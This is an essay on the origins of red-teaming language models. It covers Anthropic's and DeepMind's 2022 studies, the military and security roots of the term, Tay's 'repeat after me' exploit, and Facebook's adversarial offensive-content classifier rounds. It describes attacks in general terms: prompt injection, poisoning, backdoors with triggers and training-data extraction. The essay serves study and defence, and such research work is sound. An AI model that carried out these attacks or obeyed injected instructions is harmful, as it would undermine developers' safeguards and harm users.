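# Where frontier labs' red-teaming of language models came from

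## What is red-teaming of a language model, and what would count as its origin?

Red-teaming a language model means trying to make it fail or do harm, on behalf of the people responsible for it, so that they can find and fix its faults. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model adapted to hold a conversation. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now red-team their models before releasing them. They took up the practice within a few years, and several quite different fields have some claim to be its origin.

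In one red-teaming conversation from 2022, a tester tried to get private details about a person from an AI assistant built by Anthropic, and the assistant produced a street address. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, reported that the address matched no real place; the model had apparently invented it. They still blacked out the address and the name. The tester was one of 324 crowdworkers, people paid by the task to write or label data through an online platform. Anthropic had asked them to "make the AI behave badly".

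Anthropic used answers like this one as training data. At each turn of a conversation, the crowdworker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful. Anthropic used the choices from nearly 18,000 conversations with one version of the assistant to train a second model to give low scores to replies that people would probably find harmful. It then used the scores to filter replies, with the assistant drafting sixteen and keeping the two that scored best. It also used them to train the assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model over many rounds until it tends to produce replies that people, or a model of people's preferences, rate highly.

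The tester can itself be a language model. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a DeepMind model write questions, such as "If you were invisible, what would you do?", and had a chatbot answer them. A classifier then labelled each answer as offensive or not. Developers could use the failures to decide which examples to delete from the training text, which phrases to block, and how to change the standing instructions at the start of each conversation.

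### What red-teaming is not

People disagree about what counts as red-teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six published exercises and found no consensus on the purpose of the work, who should do it or what should happen to the findings. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body to which Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have contributed case studies. Its definition, in *What is red teaming?*, covers threats to a system's data and infrastructure as well as bad answers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more loosely still, and counts hackers and everyday users among those who do it. The narrower sense requires testers to act on behalf of those responsible, so it excludes people who break a chatbot's rules for amusement. They may use the same tricks, but no one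 has undertaken to fix the problems they find.

A benchmark puts the same fixed questions to every model so that anyone can compare their scores. A red-teamer reads the model's last answer and changes the attack in response. The two kinds of test can give different results. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found in fixed tests that a model was less toxic when fourteen examples of good behaviour were placed before the conversation. When crowdworkers attacked such a model live, Ganguli and colleagues saw no discernible improvement, and they suspected that the fixed prompts were less adversarial. Companies also use red-teaming to build benchmarks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, more than 50 Microsoft specialists attacked Bing Chat in weekly sprints during its development, and the examples they found became the starting point for larger datasets that measured the same faults at scale.

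An audit checks a system or a company against a standard fixed in advance, usually so that outsiders can rely on the result. Feffer and colleagues cite Wood and Duggan, two writers on computer security, who warn that red-teaming "is not an audit" and that people who expect a verdict may share less about the weaknesses they already know of.

Red-teaming is harder to separate from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable grave harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) gives examples from the labs' policies, such as helping to develop biological weapons, assisting cyberattacks, or replicating without human help. These evaluations measure what a model is able to do, whereas a red-teamer typically tries to find out what someone can get it to do despite its safeguards. But the techniques overlap. In *Safety evaluations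 and standards for AI*, Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that tests models for such abilities, describes evaluations ranging from cheap automatic benchmarks to months of probing by many researchers. Anthropic used the name "frontier threats red teaming" for its 2023 work with biosecurity experts, who used a version of the model without the usual monitoring to find out how much it could help an attacker. If that work counts as red-teaming, researchers concerned with catastrophe had a larger part in its origin than if the term covers only tests for offensive language.

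### Three candidate ancestors

Computer security and trust and safety are separate professions, but they count as a single candidate here because both defend a product against people who set out to abuse it. Security specialists work in government agencies, consultancies and corporate security departments, and they worry about intelligent opponents who want to break in. They took the term "red team" from military war games. Trust-and-safety staff work for internet platforms and deal with abuse by the platform's own users, such as harassment, fraud and illegal content. A security specialist would want a chatbot test to produce a list of weaknesses that a realistic attacker could exploit, while a trust-and-safety team would want it to show which of the team's content rules the chatbot breaks, and how easily.

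AI ethics researchers study the harm that AI does to people now, such as bias, stereotyping, toxic language and loss of privacy. Many work in universities or in institutes such as AI Now, which was founded in November 2017 according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). Others have worked inside technology companies. The harms they describe often need no attacker, since a model can insult a group of people in reply to an innocent question. These researchers would want a test to show who gets hurt, and would probably trust a score less than other researchers do. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compares 4,226 ethics papers with 2,182 safety papers, found automated metrics in 68.5% of the ethics papers and 93.8% of the safety papers.

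Existential-safety researchers are those who say their main concern is that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable, irreversible catastrophe. They gathered at university centres such as the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, in small non-profits, and in the labs' safety teams. Many came through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, or through longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do today. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who described a close-knit community that met on forums and forecasting platforms and had a large influence on policy for its size. A rude answer from a model matters little to these researchers, except perhaps as practice for controlling something worse. They would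 want a test that gives early warning that a model can do, or is inclined to do, something irreversible, and that gives someone grounds to stop the release.

### Who claims the descent?

The history is less settled than summaries suggest. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024), a proposal for an academic workshop, listed the practice's trajectory among the things participants should try to understand.

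Security is the proposed origin with the most explicit advocates. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace red-teaming in a single line from military war games through cybersecurity to AI. They add that few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. That may be true of the field at large, but DeepMind and Anthropic researchers had already used the term in paper titles that year. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also notes in *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* that the idea of an "AI red team" is several years older than the present wave of generative AI. The larger gap in Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta's account is that they don't name a person or document that brought the practice from cybersecurity to AI.

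In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI and cyber red teams would both do better work if they saw AI red-teaming as a "domain-specific evolution of cyber red-teaming". Their argument is about how to organise the work, although the phrase sounds like a claim about history. They draw on a review that found the two communities working mostly independently. It covered 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. No cyber team attacked an AI component, and no AI team reported ordinary steps of a security exercise such as scanning or vulnerability analysis. AI red-teaming could still have descended from cyber red-teaming, since two fields can drift apart after one borrows from the other, but these findings make it unsafe to assume that the labs adopted the whole security method. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) had described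 the connection as a prospect, saying that AI red-teaming "could form a natural extension" of the cybersecurity community.

Gillespie and colleagues come closest to claiming that red-teaming came from trust and safety, the other half of the same candidate. They write that red-teaming "echoes the early days of commercial content moderation" and point out that the two have strikingly similar categories of concern, from hate speech and harassment to self-harm and child abuse. They draw lessons from this parallel but do not argue that one practice produced the other. No comparably direct claim seems to exist for AI ethics research, so the case for it has to rest on what the early red-teaming papers cite.

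There also seems to be no clear published statement that existential-safety researchers made red-teaming the norm inside the labs. The closest is Scott Alexander's blog post *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023), though it never mentions red-teaming. Alexander credits the effective altruism movement with developing RLHF and with getting OpenAI and other companies to commit to having ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, test their models for dangerous behaviour before release. In another copy of the post, the companies only "work with" ARC Evals.

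His standard of credit is also generous. He counts an achievement if effective altruists either paid for it or did the work, and he admits to "slightly conflating" them with rationalists and people who fear AI doom, two neighbouring groups. He offers evidence for RLHF, where by his count at least two of the original paper's six authors, including lead author Paul Christiano, identify as effective altruists, but none of his footnotes covers the tests before release. A contributor to an online discussion, *What are the best examples of progress in AI Safety research*, was more cautious about this sort of influence, and expected the governance of the labs to be important but "less directly traceable to AI safety work".

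### Five strands, and the evidence for each

These claims often concern different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. A lab could take the term from the military, a procedure from chatbot researchers and a list of harms from a social network's rules. Tracing the origin of red-teaming therefore requires separate evidence for each of five strands.

| Strand | What would show inheritance |
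|---|---|
| The word | An early document on AI that uses "red team" and states where the term comes from |
| The method | Citations, and above all the researchers' own account of what inspired the design of the test |
| The list of harms | A note of the taxonomy or rulebook that supplied the categories |
| The people and money | Author lists, notes on who did what, earlier careers, funding acknowledgements |
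| The rule that testing comes before release | Dated policies and system cards (the reports on tests and risks that developers publish with a model) showing that tests came first and that a decision depended on them |

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) introduces red-teaming as "a common tool in cybersecurity and military practice" and recommends it for AI, which is clear evidence of where the word came from. The 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues covers the next three strands and names different sources for each. They describe their method as most similar to two earlier studies in which crowdworkers tried to draw offensive remarks from chatbots. For the list of harms, they consulted research taxonomies, the content-moderation guidelines of internet companies and the hundred most harmful conversations in their own data. They also interviewed trust-and-safety professionals,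 but the advice they report concerned the welfare of the testers, so the interviews are evidence of contact with that profession but not much evidence of where the attacks came from.

The rule about release requires stricter proof than the other four. Evidence that a company tested a model one month and released it the next shows the order of events, but not whether anyone would have held the model back or who insisted on the test.

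Resemblance between two practices is weak evidence that one came from the other, because similar problems produce similar answers. A social network and a chatbot company both have some users who want hateful or sexual material, and each would probably arrive at much the same list of forbidden topics independently. The fact that one practice came first is even weaker evidence. Gillespie and colleagues repeat the observation that the Catholic church had a "Devil's Advocate" in the thirteenth century, whose task was to argue against candidates for sainthood. That office is centuries older than any red team, but nobody supposes that OpenAI took its methods from it. Showing descent requires evidence of how the practice was passed on, such as a citation, a shared author, a consultant or a grant. The case is stronger if the practice is so unusual that two groups would be unlikely to invent it separately.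 Missing citations do not rule out descent, since people carry habits from one job to the next without citing them.

Today's labels can mislead in the same way. *Whose Safety?* counts 422 red-teaming papers as AI safety research, 19.3% of its total for that field, and classes them separately from ethics research. It also finds that catastrophic risks are almost absent from the safety papers. The count covers 2020 to 2025 and reflects how the paper sorts the field now, but a subject now classed as safety may have started elsewhere.

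People need sorting as well, and what they say they are trying to prevent, together with what they have published, is a better guide than their employer or funding. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collects AI-safety papers partly by using a list of organisations that includes Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta alongside the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. That may work for a large survey, but applied to the origin of red-teaming it would decide the question in advance, because anything Anthropic's staff did would count as safety work simply because they worked there. Funding is unreliable too, because a donor who fears extinction can pay for a study of racist jokes.

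By that rule, some people belong to two traditions because they have a record in both fields, and we can't tell from their names alone which field supplied a paper's method. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which proposed a professional community of AI red-teamers, limited its discussion to safety and security because of its contributors' expertise. Anthropic's Societal Impacts and Alignment groups created the crowdworkers' dataset together.

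## What did security and content moderation supply?

The term "red team" came to AI from the military by way of computer security, but it is less clear whether a method came with it. By 2022, trust and safety staff had years of practice in deciding what websites should refuse to show people and in paying others to review that material.

### Where the word came from

Histories of red-teaming tend to merge the history of war-gaming with that of the term "red team". Majumdar and colleagues begin with Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that they say the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Lieutenant Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son designed it, with blue pieces for the Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. Majumdar and colleagues hold that this colour scheme established the idea of a red team, but they give no example of anyone using the phrase in the nineteenth century. Gillespie and colleagues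 credit the US military with coining the phrase, and say that red referred to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in the Cold War.

The evidence for the name better fits the American account than the Prussian one, though Prussia has a claim to the game itself. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team stood for the Soviet Union and a blue team for the United States. The colours did not always mean an enemy and a home side, even then. In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, had a red team and a blue team look into which contractor should build an experimental aircraft.

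In a war game, the red team played the opponent as well as it could. According to StrategyPage's military affairs column *Murphy's Law* (2015), the US Army adopted more realistic games in the late 1970s, which let commanders try out war plans that would otherwise have had no serious test before combat. Later the armed forces also had red teams question how their own commanders planned to fight, which StrategyPage describes as a new job. The Army's school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge assumptions and bring contrary views into planning. Majumdar and colleagues link the school to the intelligence failures before 11 September 2001 and in Iraq. The school eventually renamed its *Red Team Handbook* the *Applied Critical Thinking Handbook*. *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes a doctrine note under which red teams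 should be "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate" from the intelligence staff, so that they do not repeat the staff's mistakes.

People were attacking computer systems on the owners' behalf before anyone called them a red team. The US Air Force hired James Anderson in 1971 to run "tiger teams" against an operating system called Multics, according to The CyberWire's *red teaming (noun)*. Anderson's 1972 report set out a way to break into such systems, and The CyberWire regards it as the basis of all penetration testing since. Majumdar and colleagues credit the National Security Agency with the first red teams in computer security, which examined classified systems in the 1980s. So computer specialists seem to have had the practice for about a decade before they adopted its military name. AI researchers, too, could have adopted the term for something they already did.

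The term "red-teaming" had come to cover a wide range of methods. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues), a report by the research institute Data & Society and the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), groups the established ones into three families. In alternative analysis, someone builds the best possible case against the prevailing view. In a simulation, people act out an attack or a disaster. In a vulnerability probe, someone tries to make a real system fail. Computer security uses this third family most.

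### How a security red team works

Suppose a hospital hires a red team. The two sides first agree on rules of engagement, which set out what the team may attack, what it must leave alone, what legal protection it has and how it will report its findings. They also write a threat model, which describes who is likely to attack the hospital and that attacker's aims, resources and habits. The attacker might be a criminal gang that locks patient records and demands a ransom.

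The team then imitates that gang. If the gang usually begins with a fake email to an employee, the team sends one too, even if it knows a cleverer way in. Security specialists call this adversary emulation, and Sinha and colleagues treat it as the defining feature of red-teaming. It is meant to save effort, because a hospital has more weaknesses than it can fix, and the most urgent are those that a real attacker would probably use.

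During the attack the team scans the network, looks for weak points, exploits one and tries to get from there to the records. Afterwards the team demonstrates the weakness in a written report and argues how serious it is. The hospital then has to fix it. If the weakness is in a product that other hospitals use, the team or the hospital tells the manufacturer and allows time for a fix before anyone publishes the details.

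A penetration test is narrower than a red-team exercise. A penetration tester might examine the hospital's website for patients, find three ways past the login page and rank them by severity. A red team would also check whether the help desk resets a password for a stranger who sounds upset, and whether anyone notices the intruder. Defenders usually know that a penetration test is coming, but often don't know about a red-team exercise. A cybersecurity practitioner interviewed by Singh and colleagues, whom they call Will, took the broad view further. "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models," he said. He saw it as telling people that they needed a risk assessment.

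### From attacking networks to attacking AI

Researchers studied attacks on machine learning long before chatbots became popular. Singh and colleagues cite a 2004 paper, *Adversarial Classification*, and by 2012 others had shown how to poison a model by tampering with the data it learns from. An adversarial example is an input that makes a classifier give the wrong label, often an image with changes too small for a person to notice. Attackers can also copy a model by asking it many questions, work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or recover passages of that data word for word.

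The last step of the security procedure is hard to apply to these attacks, because the owner often can't repair what the team finds. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary software fault with a small code change, but Sinha and colleagues point out that researchers have studied adversarial examples on image classifiers for over a decade with little progress against them. They compare such faults to Spectre, a weakness in modern processors that engineers can make harder to exploit but cannot remove. Disclosure has also worked poorly. OpenAI patched a way to extract training data after researchers reported it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

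Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, four years before DeepMind and Anthropic published their first papers on red-teaming language models. Microsoft described the team as a group of experts from several fields specialising in "thinking like attackers and probing AI systems for failures". Singh and colleagues write that the team widened red-teaming beyond security flaws to include what companies call "responsible AI" issues, such as offensive or false output.

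The date of that change matters because Microsoft's team set a precedent for the labs if it was testing for offensive output by 2021, but may have been following them if it began in 2023. Singh and colleagues give no date, and their wording could mean that the team had the wider remit from the start. The two accounts they rely on, a post on Microsoft's security blog and an article in *Wired*, both appeared in August 2023, after ChatGPT had made the subject fashionable. There is therefore good evidence that Microsoft had a security red team for AI early on, but only weak evidence that the team was the first to test for offensive language.

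In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, worked with eleven other organisations to release a catalogue of attacks on machine learning. The catalogue, now called ATLAS, lists techniques that attackers have used against AI systems or that red teams have demonstrated. It gives red teams the shared record of attackers' behaviour that they need for adversary emulation, and is probably the clearest example of a security method being carried over to AI. But each entry must involve an attacker, so a model's racist answer to a polite question would not be included.

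Other companies applied security methods to AI. In an article after the DEF CON hacker conference of August 2023, where thousands of people signed up to attack chatbots, CSET describes the approaches that several companies had recently published. Google's attacks included stealing a model and planting a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the model behave in a chosen way when its input contains a trigger word. Nvidia examined the whole development process and added tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined failure. These accounts show that large technology companies had people who knew the security method and used it on AI, but they do not connect those people with the DeepMind and Anthropic researchers who wrote the 2022 papers.

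### What trust and safety had learned

In the mid-2000s internet companies began releasing software rapidly and improving it while people used it. Singh and colleagues argue that this left less time for testing before release, so companies came to rely on outsiders to find faults. By the early 2010s Google and Facebook were running bug bounties, which pay independent hackers for reporting weaknesses, although only a few years earlier most companies would have been more likely to threaten hackers than pay them.

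Social media companies used the public to deal with offensive material, much as bug bounties use it to deal with security flaws. They gave users a button to flag a post, with a short menu of complaints such as harassment, hate speech or explicit content. Flagging let a company cover far more material than its staff could read, but it had known defects. The menu limited complaints to a few categories, users couldn't see how the company reached its decisions, and organised groups could flag an opponent's posts together to get them removed. Companies added automatic filters, and when these proved insufficient, they hired moderators through contractors, often in poorer countries where the work cost less.

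Much of the abuse these moderators dealt with did not compromise any computer system. A harassment campaign, for example, uses a platform's ordinary features as designed, but for a purpose the designers did not want. Singh and colleagues call such harms "sociotechnical exploits", because they depend on people and the platform's design as well as on code. This idea lets a company treat abusive speech as a security problem, and it applies easily to language models. Language models also raise the stakes for the company, because it is now the author of the speech. A practitioner called Sam told Singh and colleagues that people hold a company's model to a higher standard than they hold its users, because they hear the model's words as the company's own.

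Singh and colleagues trace public red-teaming of generative AI to the hackers who became security professionals from the 1980s onwards and to content moderation on social media. They draw on a survey of the literature, interviews with 26 practitioners and participants, and observation of three public events. One was the chatbot contest at DEF CON. In another, the AI Democracy Projects had election officials and other experts compare five models' answers to questions about voting. The third, in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, was about uses of AI in Black communities.

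The word "public" limits what this can show about the labs. Events in which volunteers test a finished chatbot resemble bug bounties and flagging far more than a lab's internal research does. Singh and colleagues do extend the claim to the labs, writing that in 2022, before ChatGPT, the main developers began to draw on "established security tactics". They count hiring hackers and experts, passing moderation to crowdworkers and filtering content automatically among these tactics. They cite no source for the borrowing, and their evidence is the similarity between the practices and the order in which they appeared. ARVA co-produced the report and was also involved in hosting the DEF CON event. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* lists ARVA as the affiliation of two of its three authors, so the two histories are not independent.

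### Moderators and red-teamers

Gillespie and colleagues compare red-teamers and content moderators as workers. All four authors work at Microsoft Research, and their essay draws on their earlier studies of AI and digital labour rather than new data. Social media companies first asked their own engineers and other employees to judge what was harmful. An early rule of thumb was "Feel bad? Take it down". Because these employees had little in common with most of the world's users, they often underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. When the volume grew, the companies handed the work to contractors. Gillespie and colleagues see AI companies taking the same path, from in-house teams that write their own lists of harms to crowdworkers, overseas vendors and small specialist firms.

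The work may also harm red-teamers and moderators in similar ways. Moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder and have sued their employers over it. Red-teamers read similar material, which gets worse the better they do their job. Gillespie and colleagues admit that there is little empirical research on how this affects them, though one recent study found that red-teamers, moderators and data labellers face similar psychological difficulties. Companies have warned testers about content, let them opt out of topics and encouraged breaks. Trust and safety demonstrably contributed to this concern for workers, through Anthropic's interviews with people in the field about its crowdworkers' welfare.

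Moderators judge material that other people have made, whereas red-teamers have to produce it themselves, often by pretending to be a trafficker or a terrorist and planning as that person would. Gillespie and colleagues quote a red-teamer who said, "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." They add that this can cause moral injury, the distress of having acted against one's own conscience, and they compare it to the loss of self that some undercover police officers describe. Moderators could have taught the labs which categories to worry about and how to staff the work, but they had no practice of provoking a system to see what it would do, so trust and safety is an unlikely source of the method.

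### "Not really red-teaming"

Many security professionals don't think the labs' practice should be called red-teaming. A cybersecurity practitioner called Gavin told Singh and colleagues that his community gets "really salty" when it sees tests for fairness or ethics, and says "that's not really red-teaming". Will complained that much of it only checks for ordinary faults that developers should have looked for before release. He said red teams are for "the stuff you haven't considered". CSET reports that some experts consider prompting a chatbot for bad answers closer to stress testing, in which engineers push a product beyond its normal conditions of use. It adds that limiting red-teaming to such prompting leaves out the many AI systems that don't take instructions in ordinary language.

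OpenAI partly conceded the point in its GPT-4 system card. In passages that Singh and colleagues quote, the company calls for clearer terminology and says it uses "red teamers" for everyone who did stress testing, boundary testing or red-teaming, both for simplicity and to match the language it had used with its collaborators.

Sinha and colleagues mainly object that red-teamers often don't specify an adversary. A researcher who gets a chatbot to explain something dangerous may not have asked who would want the explanation, or whether that person could find it more easily with a web search. Without a threat model, the researcher may put great effort into an attack that no one would carry out. Majumdar and colleagues object that AI companies red-team a model only after they have made it. They think red-teaming should begin when someone first proposes a product, and should ask whether anyone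 ought to build it at all. They also accuse cybersecurity of having "coopted" red-teaming as a purely adversarial exercise.

These critics defend different earlier versions of red-teaming. Sinha and colleagues want AI testers to behave more like a computer security team, while Majumdar and colleagues believe that computer security had already narrowed the military idea. If Majumdar and colleagues are right, the term had changed its meaning once before it reached AI, so a further change does not prove that AI red-teaming came from somewhere else.

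The reply to the objection is that language models also harm people who aren't attacking them. In the Adversarial Nibbler challenge of July 2023, the organisers asked the public for harmless-looking prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. A request for people eating fried chicken and watermelon returned racist stereotypes of Black people. Prompts that combined "full body" with words such as "beach" and "ocean" returned nudity. Gillespie and colleagues describe a person with a history of eating disorders who asks a chatbot for dieting advice. A threat model built around a hostile gang would not cover any of these cases. A responsible AI practitioner called Paras told Singh and colleagues, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

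Language models also make it harder to distinguish a user from an attacker. Gavin explained that a language model receives its owner's instructions and the user's text in the same stream, so a user can write text that the model treats as an instruction. Anyone who can use the model can therefore attack it, without tools and perhaps without meaning to. Security specialists define a vulnerability as a condition that lets someone violate a security policy, stated or implied. A company with a policy against racist output could count a racist answer as a vulnerability without stretching that definition very far.

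The reply is a good argument for running the tests but a weaker one for calling them red-teaming, since a company could look for harm to ordinary users and call the work quality assurance. Sinha and colleagues also report the objection that AI differs in kind from other software and that security's procedures would impose the wrong structure on a young field. They answer that real attackers target the weakest part of a product, whether or not it is AI. That is true of attackers, but it doesn't address harm to ordinary users, such as the person with the eating disorder.

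### Did the method come with the word?

If the critics describe current practice correctly, the labs may have adopted the term "red-teaming" without the method. Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker study fits this reading. The company gave its testers no particular adversary to imitate and let them decide what was harmful. They could attack only through conversation, with no network, building or help desk to target. The AI papers in the review that Sinha and colleagues cite also left out the stage before an engagement, when a security team and its client agree on the rules. That stage takes little effort and would suit a chatbot test as well as a hospital test, so its absence is stronger evidence that the method was not adopted than the absence of network scanning, which a tester with only a text box could hardly do.

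Labs' red-teaming still includes some of the security procedure, such as attacking a system on its owner's behalf and making repairs based on what the attacks reveal. A lab could have adopted the whole security method and dropped the parts that made no sense for a language model, such as copying the habits of known attackers, since chatbots had few of those in 2022. But researchers could also have arrived at the shared features without any help from security, since almost anyone looking for faults in a conversational program will end up talking to it and trying to trip it up.

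The missing steps are consistent with both explanations, so the Anthropic team's own comparison of its method with earlier chatbot studies is more important evidence. Security may still have contributed indirectly, because a secure-programming contest inspired a chatbot study in the late 2010s.

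## How did chatbot researchers come to attack their own systems?

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot called Tay, designed to talk like a good-natured young American woman. Within hours it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. Over the next six years, researchers at Facebook and Google began asking people to attack the researchers' own systems, roughly as Twitter users had attacked Tay, and used the results to train safer ones.

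### What went wrong with Tay

One trick that needed no skill was telling Tay "repeat after me," which could get it to post whatever the user typed next, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), a student newspaper. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users" in a statement quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Repetition probably wasn't the whole problem, since eWeek also reported that Tay first parroted users and then produced inflammatory messages of its own.

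Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised for Tay that Friday, as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). In passages that The Johns Hopkins News-Letter quotes, Lee wrote that Microsoft had "prepared for many types of abuses" but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", which strangers had discovered within a day. He also said that Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it could "better anticipate malicious intent", which made a release depend, at least on paper, on a judgement about safety. Microsoft then put Tay back online by accident on 30 March while testing it, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

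Marty Wolf, Keith Miller and Frances Grodzinsky drew a lesson from Tay in their 2017 article *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, which Facebook's chatbot researchers cited repeatedly. As Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) summarise it in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, anyone who releases a system that learns from its users should expect attacks and plan for them. Xu and colleagues then claimed more broadly that any model "deployed to face users" has to withstand attack. Tay doesn't quite prove that, because it learned from the people who were abusing it, whereas Facebook had trained its models in advance.

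But Xu and colleagues had other evidence that chatbots attract abuse. In one earlier study, people used almost 30 times as much profanity with the chatbot Cleverbot as with another person. Other studies suggested that one in ten conversations with a chatbot may contain unprovoked abuse from the human. A chatbot trained only on polite text would not have learned how to respond to abuse, and might even agree with it, since chatbots of the time tended to agree with whatever a user said.

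### From a programming contest to a chatbot study

In 2016 Andrew Ruef and colleagues described Build It, Break It, Fix It, a contest in writing secure software. Teams wrote programs, looked for security holes in one another's work and then repaired their own. The next year Allyson Ettinger and colleagues adapted the idea for natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Their "builders" made systems for tasks such as deciding whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion, and their "breakers" wrote examples that the systems got wrong. The breakers were looking for errors in general, rather than offensive language.

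Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) took the name and idea of *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* from Ruef's contest and Ettinger's adaptation of it, and they credit both. This gives a documented path from computer security to chatbot research, which the histories by security specialists lack. Only part of the security method carried over, because a programming contest has no client, no rules of engagement and no particular criminal to imitate. Facebook took from it the practice of having some people break what others have built, and then repairing it.

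Facebook's first target was a classifier that sorted messages into offensive and safe. A company could use it to filter forum posts, or a chatbot's replies before they are sent. Dinan and colleagues built it by training BERT, a language model from Google, on about 115,000 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had collected these comments to help identify personal attacks online. The starting data therefore came from content moderation, although the procedure came from security.

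Next, crowdworkers tried to break the classifier by writing messages that they considered offensive but that it marked as safe. The researchers defined an offensive message as one that would be out of place in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. Workers could earn up to five points, with two attempts at each so that they could learn from a failure. The points didn't affect their pay, though the researchers gave bonuses for good effort. Half the time, the researchers suggested a topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, to make the messages more varied.

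The researchers then retrained the classifier with the successful attacks included and invited workers to attack the new version. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one. The researchers collected 1,000 attacks in each of three rounds. For comparison, they asked workers for another 3,000 offensive messages without giving them a classifier to beat.

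The attacks became harder to write, and workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of five in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The attacks also had to be less obvious. About 18% of the ordinary offensive messages contained profanity, compared with just over 1% of the third-round attacks. Many attacks relied on negation, on figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass", or on general knowledge, for example that many cultures find it offensive to eat cats.

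### Did the attacks make the classifier better?

Nine in ten of the messages in the main tests were safe. A classifier that marked everything as safe would therefore be right 90% of the time, and would catch nothing. Dinan and colleagues instead judged their classifiers mainly by the F1 score for offensive messages, which combines two percentages. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are offensive, and recall is the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags. The formula is:

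F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both percentages are high, so a classifier can't score well by flagging everything, which lowers its precision, or by flagging only the most blatant insults, which lowers its recall. The table shows the F1 scores, out of 100, for the original classifier and for the versions trained on all three rounds of extra data.

| Training data | Test on Wikipedia comments | Test on ordinary offensive messages | Test on attacks, all rounds |
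|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments only | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Wikipedia comments and ordinary offensive messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Wikipedia comments and attacks | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The test on attacks contained 300 offensive messages and 2,700 safe ones, none of which the classifiers had seen in training. The percentages that Dinan and colleagues give for each round imply that the classifier trained on attacks flagged 277 messages, 195 of them correctly. Its precision was therefore 70.4% and its recall 65%, which gives an F1 of 67.6. The classifier trained on ordinary offensive messages flagged only 112, 86 of them correctly. Its precision was slightly higher, at 76.8%, but its recall was only 28.7% because it missed 214 of the 300 attacks.

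The original classifier scored 0.0 on the test because the researchers had kept only the attacks that it marked as safe. The version trained on the first round scored zero on the second-round attacks for the same reason. The share of first-round messages that got past the original classifier, 74.3%, is a better measure of how weak it was.

The comparison between the two retrained classifiers is more informative. By the third round, the one trained on more examples of ordinary abuse caught 8 attacks out of 100, and the one trained on attacks still caught only 50. The test favoured the classifier trained on attacks, because its training messages were collected in the same way as the test messages. On ordinary offensive messages it scored 83.7, below the other classifier's 88.0. The experiment supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that a system has to train on attacks to resist them.

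Training on attacks also lowered the classifier's F1 on the Wikipedia comments from 83.3 to 78.0. Its recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but its precision dropped from 85.3% to 71.4%, which means it caught more of the offensive comments but wrongly flagged many more harmless ones. This trade-off may have had more to do with the model than with the method. Two years later, a newer Facebook classifier trained on the same kinds of data scored 85.0 on the Wikipedia comments and 80.4 on the attacks.

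Dinan and colleagues then ran a fourth round in which workers saw part of a conversation and had to add an offensive reply. The average score rose again, to 2.89, because a sentence that is harmless on its own can be cruel in context, such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" in reply to "Should I hurt myself?" A classifier given the earlier messages reached an F1 of 66.4 on these replies, compared with 59.0 for one given only the reply.

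### From the filter to the chatbot

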